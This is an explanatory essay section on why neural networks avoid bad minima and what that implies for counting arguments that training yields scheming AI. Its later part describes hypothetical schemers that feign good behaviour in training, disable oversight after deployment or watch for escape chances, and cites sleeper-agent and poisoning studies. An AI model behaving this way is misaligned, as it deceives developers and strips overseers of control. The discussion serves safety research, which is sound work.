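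The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for SGD, Adam and several other optimisers. Among functions that fit the training data, the estimated probability varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most likely functions had low test error. Training almost always ended at one of these. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main reason the networks generalise and that the optimiser has a smaller effect. For instance, changing the batch size altered how often Adam found each function, but changing the learning rate could offset this.

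Pakman and colleagues object that this conclusion rests on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, that don't directly apply to practical networks. The comparison also covers only functions that turned up in the samples, so it doesn't show how SGD treats very rare ones. And agreement over hundreds of orders of magnitude leaves room for differences that matter in practice. If SGD finds the best functions ten times as often as random draws do, the two frequencies will look almost the same on that scale, but the average test errors may differ greatly. The close agreement is therefore compatible with Peleg and Hein's finding that random fits made over four times as many test errors as well-trained networks.

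Mingard and colleagues (2025) similarly use the preference for simple functions to explain why large networks generalise at all, and treat further improvement as a separate question. They also acknowledge that SGD probably helps networks learn useful features, which drawing weights at random doesn't explain.

### How many examples rule out the bad fits?

If random weights have a reasonable chance of computing the target function, we can calculate how much training data makes bad fits rare. Let $p$ be the probability that a random draw computes the target function exactly. Guess and check needs at most $1/p$ draws on average, because a network that computes the target always fits the training data. It may stop earlier, at a network that fits the training data without computing the target.

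A function with test error $\varepsilon$ gets one random example right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. It gets all $n$ training examples right with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

Since guess and check tries about $1/p$ functions, the chance that any function with an error of at least $\varepsilon$ survives is at most about $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$. To make this no larger than $\delta$, we need

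$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose $p = 2^{-1000}$, and we want a test error below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. Then $\ln(1/p)\approx 693$ and $\ln(1/\delta)\approx 3$, so about 7,000 examples are enough. Nobody could run this procedure, because it would take around $10^{301}$ draws. But the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$, so it can be manageable even when the chance of drawing the target is minute.

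The number of draws varies from run to run and can exceed $1/p$. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* allows for this by replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $3\ln(2/\delta)$, which raises the requirement in this example by only about 80.

We can get the same bound by comparing volumes instead of counting draws. The weights that compute the target always fit, so fitting weights make up at least a share $p$ of the distribution. Weights that fit but have an error of at least $\varepsilon$ make up at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ of it, on average over training sets. The expected share of bad fits among all fits is therefore at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$. With 14,000 examples instead of 7,000, this bound falls to about $10^{-307}$, so bad global minima are almost impossible to draw.

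The argument works only if random weights compute the target function with relatively high probability. For the most common function in the network with seven inputs, $p$ is about 1/89, and the formula requires 75 examples. For a function of average probability, $2^{-128}$, it requires 917, more than the 128 possible inputs.

For real images nobody knows $p$, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used the probability that random weights fit the training set. This probability is at least as large as $p$, and a Gaussian process can estimate it. They split each dataset's ten classes into two groups and used 10,000 training images. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the resulting upper limit on test error was 13.4 percent, while trained networks averaged 2.3 percent. That limit implies that random weights would fit the 10,000 labels with a probability of roughly $10^{-620}$, compared with $10^{-3010}$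 for coin tosses. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 48.5 percent, barely better than guessing, although trained networks averaged 32 percent. The limits are for random weights that fit the training set, and they apply to trained networks only to the extent that SGD chooses functions in the same way.

### Small networks inside large ones

The sampling argument raises the question of why $p$ should be large enough in a network with millions of weights. If a small network (the teacher) can compute the target, a large one (the student) can do so in exponentially many ways, because most of its weights are then free to vary. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* proves this for weights that take one of $Q$ values, including zero.

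Take a teacher with 10 inputs and 5 hidden units, and a student with the same inputs and 200 hidden units. Neither has biases. Five of the student's units copy the teacher's, which fixes 50 incoming and 5 outgoing weights. The other 195 units have no effect if their outgoing weights are zero, whatever their incoming weights are. So only 250 of the student's 2,200 weights have to take particular values. With $Q=16$, each of these has a chance of 1 in 16, and

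$$p \ge 16^{-250} = 2^{-1000}$$

This is the value from the sampling example, so about 7,000 training examples are enough. An ordinary bound that counts every possible student would require about 61,000.

However, a wider student needs more examples, because every unused unit must have an outgoing weight of zero. A student with 400 hidden units needs about 12,500 examples. Deeper networks need even more, because an unused unit has many outgoing weights, and the number of fixed weights grows with the teacher's width times the student's. Fewer are needed if each unit has its own scale factor, as in many normalised networks, because setting that one number to zero switches the unit off.

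The theorem assumes that a small teacher matches the target exactly, but nobody knows how small such a teacher could be for real images. The paper therefore calculates what size of teacher would make its formula match results on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 with 30 percent test error and two-bit weights, the teacher would have an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 weights. A network of this size can compute complicated functions, but nobody has proved that one can classify ImageNet correctly.

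### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting argument fails for continuous weights, because the chance of drawing any exact value is zero. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* gives a version for continuous weights, but only for networks with two layers of weights, and only when the data stay some distance from the teacher's boundaries. For typical random inputs, that distance was so small that the result was no better than the one for discrete weights.

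Madhow and Wang remove the restriction on depth. They draw each weight uniformly between $-M$ and $M$ in a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$, and assume that a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, computes the target almost exactly. In their proof, they build a set of large networks, called deep lifts, from the small one. In each layer, one group of units copies the small network, with weights that may vary slightly. The remaining units have biases close to $-M$, which keep their outputs at zero, so the weights leading out of them can take any value.

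The volume of this set is

$$(2M)^{F}\,\rho^{N}\,(2\rho')^{K}$$

where $F$ weights are free, $N$ weights stay within a narrow interval of width $\rho$ to copy the small network, and $K$ weights stay within intervals of width $2\rho'$ to keep the unused units off. If the small network has 5 units per layer and the large one 1,000, only about one weight in 200 is restricted. Comparing this volume with that of the bad fits, as in the sampling argument, gives an error of at most about

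$$\frac{wdWD}{n}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of inputs and outputs. Error here means the probability that a prediction is off by more than a fixed tolerance. The factor $d$ appears because a small change in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper small network generally needs narrower intervals. Some deep networks are less sensitive than this, and the bound is then better.

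Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change up to $m$ training labels by a limited amount. The random network has to fit the changed labels too, and its error on the true function is then at most about

$$\frac{W(wD+m)d}{n}$$

This requires a larger range of weights, some extra width, and inputs that aren't concentrated at particular values of their first coordinate. If only a few labels are wrong, the error still goes to zero as the training set grows. If a constant share $\epsilon$ is wrong, the bound levels off at around $W\epsilon$ for a suitable number of examples, then slowly gets worse as more are added. For a network 100 units wide with 1 percent of its labels wrong, $W\epsilon$ is 1, so the bound allows an error of 100 percent even without its other factors. Random fits may do much better than the bound, but this theorem doesn't prove that they do.

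### When random fits are no better than chance

The bounds for random fits get worse as the large network gets wider, and in matrix factorisation the fits themselves get worse too. The task there is to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. Alexander and colleagues prove that, as the width grows with the number of measurements fixed, random fits become no better than weights drawn without using the data. Their theorem covers any fixed depth and activation functions with $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, such as tanh or the identity.

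The two-by-two table with three known entries of 1 shows why. In a product of two random matrices, each entry is a sum with one term per hidden unit, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution as the number of units grows. The four entries are also uncorrelated, so in the limit they are independent, and the three known entries carry no information about the fourth. If the entries have a variance of 1, the missing one is within 0.1 of the correct value about 5 percent of the time, whether or not the other three fit. With a single hidden unit, the table always has rank one, so three entries of 1 would force the fourth to be 1.

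For normally distributed weights, the remaining advantage over chance shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem that gradient descent, by contrast, recovers the table with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows, if the network has two layers and no activation function, the measurements are suitable, and training starts from tiny random weights. They describe their result as the first proof of a case where guess and check does worse than gradient descent.

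In their experiments on five-by-five tables of rank one with 15 measurements, random fits also fell to chance level with leaky ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover. Gradient descent did worse with leaky ReLU than with tanh or no activation function.

The theorem keeps the tolerance for a fit fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't establish whether random fits would generalise if the tolerance became strict enough at each width. A further result in the paper addresses this, but only under much stronger assumptions.

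The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantees for networks that contain a small teacher. Those guarantees require more training examples as the network gets wider, while the theorem keeps the number of measurements fixed.

It also doesn't mean that wide image classifiers must fail. In matrix factorisation, each column of the table is the network's output for a separate input, and these inputs are all perpendicular. A very wide random network with one of these activation functions gives unrelated outputs for perpendicular inputs. Two photographs of ships have much more in common, so a wide random network tends to give them related outputs, and fitting one changes the odds of getting the other right. This may be why Peleg and Hein found that extra width barely changed the accuracy of random fits on images.

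### Why depth has the opposite effect

Alexander and colleagues also prove that random fits in matrix factorisation improve with depth until they are essentially perfect. When we multiply many random matrices, the strongest direction in the product grows faster than the others. If each layer stretched the strongest direction 1.5 times as much as the second strongest, it would be about 58 times as strong as the second after 10 layers and 190,000 times as strong after 30. After rescaling to a standard size, the product is therefore almost certainly close to a matrix of rank one.

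The theorem assumes that the true table also has rank one, and that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every table of rank two or less. Two tables of rank one that give nearly the same measurements must then be close to each other, because their difference has rank at most two. A random product that is close to rank one and fits the measurements must therefore be close to the true table. The probability that a random fit fails to generalise shrinks in inverse proportion to the depth. In experiments with up to ten layers, random fits approached the accuracy of gradient descent.

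This result applies to fewer cases than the one on width. It requires networks with no activation function, normally distributed weights and a rescaling step that the width theorem doesn't use. The architecture must also suit the task. If the true table had rank two, greater depth would still push random networks towards rank one, and very few of them would fit the data. Depth doesn't always help in other architectures. It made random fits worse in Peleg and Hein's image experiments, and it weakened the bias towards simple functions in the tanh networks.

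## What do bad minima say about counting arguments for misaligned AI?

Bad minima expose a flaw in one argument that AI systems will learn to deceive their developers, because the same reasoning would also imply that neural networks always overfit. The argument is about scheming, which *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes as performing well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer and a well-intentioned model can have the same training loss, just as a good and a bad minimum can.

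### Counting goals

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A model that wants to collect the coins will score well, and so will one that wants the reward itself, but these are fairly specific goals. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time might also collect the coins, if it knows it is in training and expects good scores to bring it more power later. The same is true of almost any other long-term goal, such as maximizing happiness. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance.

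Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and was trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks. But he doubts what he calls the strict counting argument, which infers that training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible models are schemers than not. The argument works if training is equally likely to produce each individual model, and he sees no good reason to assume this. Similarly, Bob may eat at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food, even if his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

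Even an enormous ratio of scheming goals to other goals might not matter. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. This works only if training favours non-schemers, either because they get a higher reward or because of gradient descent's implicit bias. Carlsmith thinks schemers may do slightly worse, because they have to spend effort working out how good behaviour serves their hidden goal and checking for chances to escape.

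He is persuaded by the version he calls the hazy counting argument, though he describes it as unprincipled and informal. According to this argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a specific reason to expect otherwise.

### The same count predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is plainly false:

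| Step | Scheming | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward. | A network needs to compute a fairly specific function to generalise. |
| Premise | A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get a high reward. | An overfitting network can do almost anything on new inputs and still fit its training data. |
| Count | More schemers than non-schemers get a high reward. | More overfitting networks than generalising ones fit the training data. |
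| Conclusion | Other things equal, training will produce a schemer. | Other things equal, training will produce a network that overfits. |

Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If the training set contains 992 of the pairs, about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit it perfectly. A function drawn uniformly at random from these would get about one in 20,000 new sums right, but trained networks generalise on this task.

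Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope show this with Huang and colleagues' poisoned networks, and the constructions of bad minima show it more generally. So the premises and the count hold for overfitting, and the mistake must be in the final step. The scheming argument takes the same step, so it needs further support too.

Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails for the same reason, since there also seem to be many ways to overfit. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. But refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it, and a figure that low requires evidence that training disfavours schemers.

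They argue briefly that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it detects subtle signs that it could escape. They also doubt that a network has a separate part that could hold any goal. In their view, a goal is mostly a convenient description of learned behaviour, so we should predict it from the behaviour in the training data. These arguments rightly focus on what training favours, but they fall well short of establishing a probability of 0.1 percent.

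### What should we count?

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. Carlsmith replied in the discussion below their essay that we often need something like this principle. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to spread our suspicion widely.

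Unlike a town, a space of possible AI systems has no obvious units to count. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

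The same ambiguity arises in the earlier network with two ReLU units, where three functions fit the single training example. If we count functions, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a probability of one in three. If we count settings of the weights, it has a probability of 10 in 14. We can separate the two parts of any such calculation by writing the odds of scheming as

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = \frac{N_s}{N_n}\times\frac{q_s}{q_n}$$

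Here $N_s$ and $N_n$ are the numbers of scheming and non-scheming solutions that do well in training, and $q_s$ and $q_n$ are the average probabilities that training produces any one of them. A counting argument estimates only $N_s/N_n$. For overfitting, the corresponding ratio of counts is enormous, but the ratio of probabilities is small enough to more than offset it, partly because random weights tend to produce simple functions. Nobody has measured $q_s/q_n$.

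Which solution a network reaches also depends on the training procedure. The same perfect fits were available to Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 from both starting points, but vanilla SGD reached one that generalized much worse when it started from weights trained on random labels.

In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one commenter argued that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable measure, unless we built in information that favours them. The post's author replied that this is itself a counting argument, over measures rather than goals. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train these systems.

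### Can a weighted count still favour schemers?

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher whose earlier version of the argument Carlsmith cites, replied in a comment on the essay that one should count programs, weighting simpler ones more heavily. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a program that needs $k$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-k}$.

Suppose a straight line through the training points takes 100 bits to specify, while a program that memorises the points takes 200 bits, plus 50 more to set its answers everywhere else. There are $2^{50}$ such memorisers, each with a probability of $2^{-250}$, so their total probability is $2^{-200}$. The 50 free bits don't change this total, because they increase the number of memorisers by the same factor that they reduce each one's probability. The line has a probability of $2^{-100}$, which is $2^{100}$ times higher, so this weighted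 count correctly predicts generalisation.

Schemers could still be more likely than aligned models. Suppose the intended goal takes 50 bits to specify. Giving the model some long-term goal takes 40 bits, and specifying which one takes another 20. Each particular long-term goal is then about 1,000 times less likely than the intended one. But there are about a million of them, so a schemer of some kind is about 1,000 times more likely than an aligned model. If having any long-term goal took 60 bits instead of 40, an aligned model would be about 1,000 times more likely than a schemer. Hubinger acknowledges that his assumption about these lengths is open to dispute.

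In his view, the absence of overfitting is a reason to worry, because networks learn simple strategies that cover a lot of data, and deception might be one. This also weakens another of Belrose and Pope's parodies, in which an overfitting network counts as simple because it can output a constant everywhere outside the training set. Such a network would have to store every training example as an exception, and for CIFAR-10 the labels alone could take about 166,000 bits. A schemer needs no such list, because the single rule of doing whatever training rewards covers every example.

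Hubinger's reply is weakest where it moves from programs to networks. One of the essay's authors objected that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Hubinger would accept a count over the network's weights, but thinks researchers don't understand that space well enough to carry one out. Even a correct count could mislead, because in matrix factorisation, solutions picked at random from those that fit the data become no better than chance as the network gets wider, while gradient descent still recovers the right table.

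Carlsmith also doubts that schemers save much. All capable models need detailed concepts such as honesty and reward, so a schemer can save only on how it specifies which of them to pursue. He expects the extra reasoning to outweigh that saving. Steven Byrnes argues in a later comment that the difficulty of deception isn't a good objection to the counting argument, because the argument concerns powerful systems that we already assume can plan and deceive. He adds that if such scheming is out of reach for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger.

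Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a weighted argument that applies directly to networks, though it assumes Bayesian inference instead of SGD. They compare a simple but misaligned solution with a more complex one that fits the training data better. After $n$ examples, the odds are approximately

$$\log\frac{P(\text{simple})}{P(\text{complex})} \approx c\log n - d\,n$$

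where $c$ is the difference in complexity and $d$ is the extra loss per example of the simple solution. The complexity measure is lower for solutions in broader basins. If $c=10$ and $d=0.001$, the simple solution is more likely until there are about 117,000 examples, and the complex one is more likely after that.

If a schemer imitates the intended behaviour perfectly, $d$ is zero and only the complexity term remains. More data of the same kind then makes the simpler model ever more likely, whether that is the schemer or the intended model. We can't tell from the formula which is simpler, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present their case as a possibility and don't measure it in a real model. They cite an experiment in which small transformers approached a simpler solution before a more complex one, in line with the formula, but in that experiment the simpler solution was the one that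 generalised.

### Same behaviour, different motives

Evidence that networks avoid bad minima comes mostly from test data that resemble the training data. More training data makes bad fits rare, because a network that often errs on such data is unlikely to get every training example right. But a schemer that behaves perfectly throughout training makes no errors on such data, so adding examples doesn't rule it out. High test accuracy is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but almost none against scheming.

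*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes how several motives could produce the same behaviour in training. A model might want reward for its own sake, seek power in the long run, or have habits tuned to its training tasks. All three kinds of model could cheat on a test when cheating raises the score. After deployment, the power-seeking model might disable its oversight, while the model with habits probably wouldn't carry out an elaborate plan unlike anything in its training.

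Another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a simpler case, in which Langosco and colleagues trained a video game agent to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Good scores on similar levels could not have revealed this. Placing the coin at random in about 2 percent of training episodes fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. So training can produce the wrong goal when two simple goals both fit the data, but a little varied data may correct it. The agent was too limited to scheme, so the experiment can't show whether this remedy would work on a model that recognised the new episodes as training.

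Counting arguments are still in use. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red, which might end up liking bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects that developers don't draw minds at random, but start from human data and earlier models. That is a good reason not to treat all possible minds as equally likely, but it doesn't determine which of the barn painter's possible motives training would favour.

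In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a later essay that responds to the book, Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well current systems already generalise to unfamiliar data. Image classifiers do so despite working in somewhat alien ways, as their mistakes on deliberately altered images show, and he thinks more powerful systems with strange motives might still behave safely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes that many goals are consistent with the same training rewards. It rates this route to deception as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's preferences among those goals and on how people use it.

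Researchers have built deceptive models on purpose, much as they have built bad minima. Hubinger cites his work on "sleeper agents", language models that he and his colleagues trained to misbehave on a particular cue. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that the researchers had trained the behaviour in directly, so its persistence is weak evidence about whether it would arise by itself. Poisoned networks are weak evidence about ordinary training for the same reason.

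Poisoned networks may still be useful for testing ways to detect hidden differences. Scherlis and Belrose distinguished their poisoned network from the ordinary one by measuring local volume on clean training images, where the two behaved alike. They hope such estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tried this on a scheming model, and nobody knows whether a schemer would occupy a smaller volume than an honest model.
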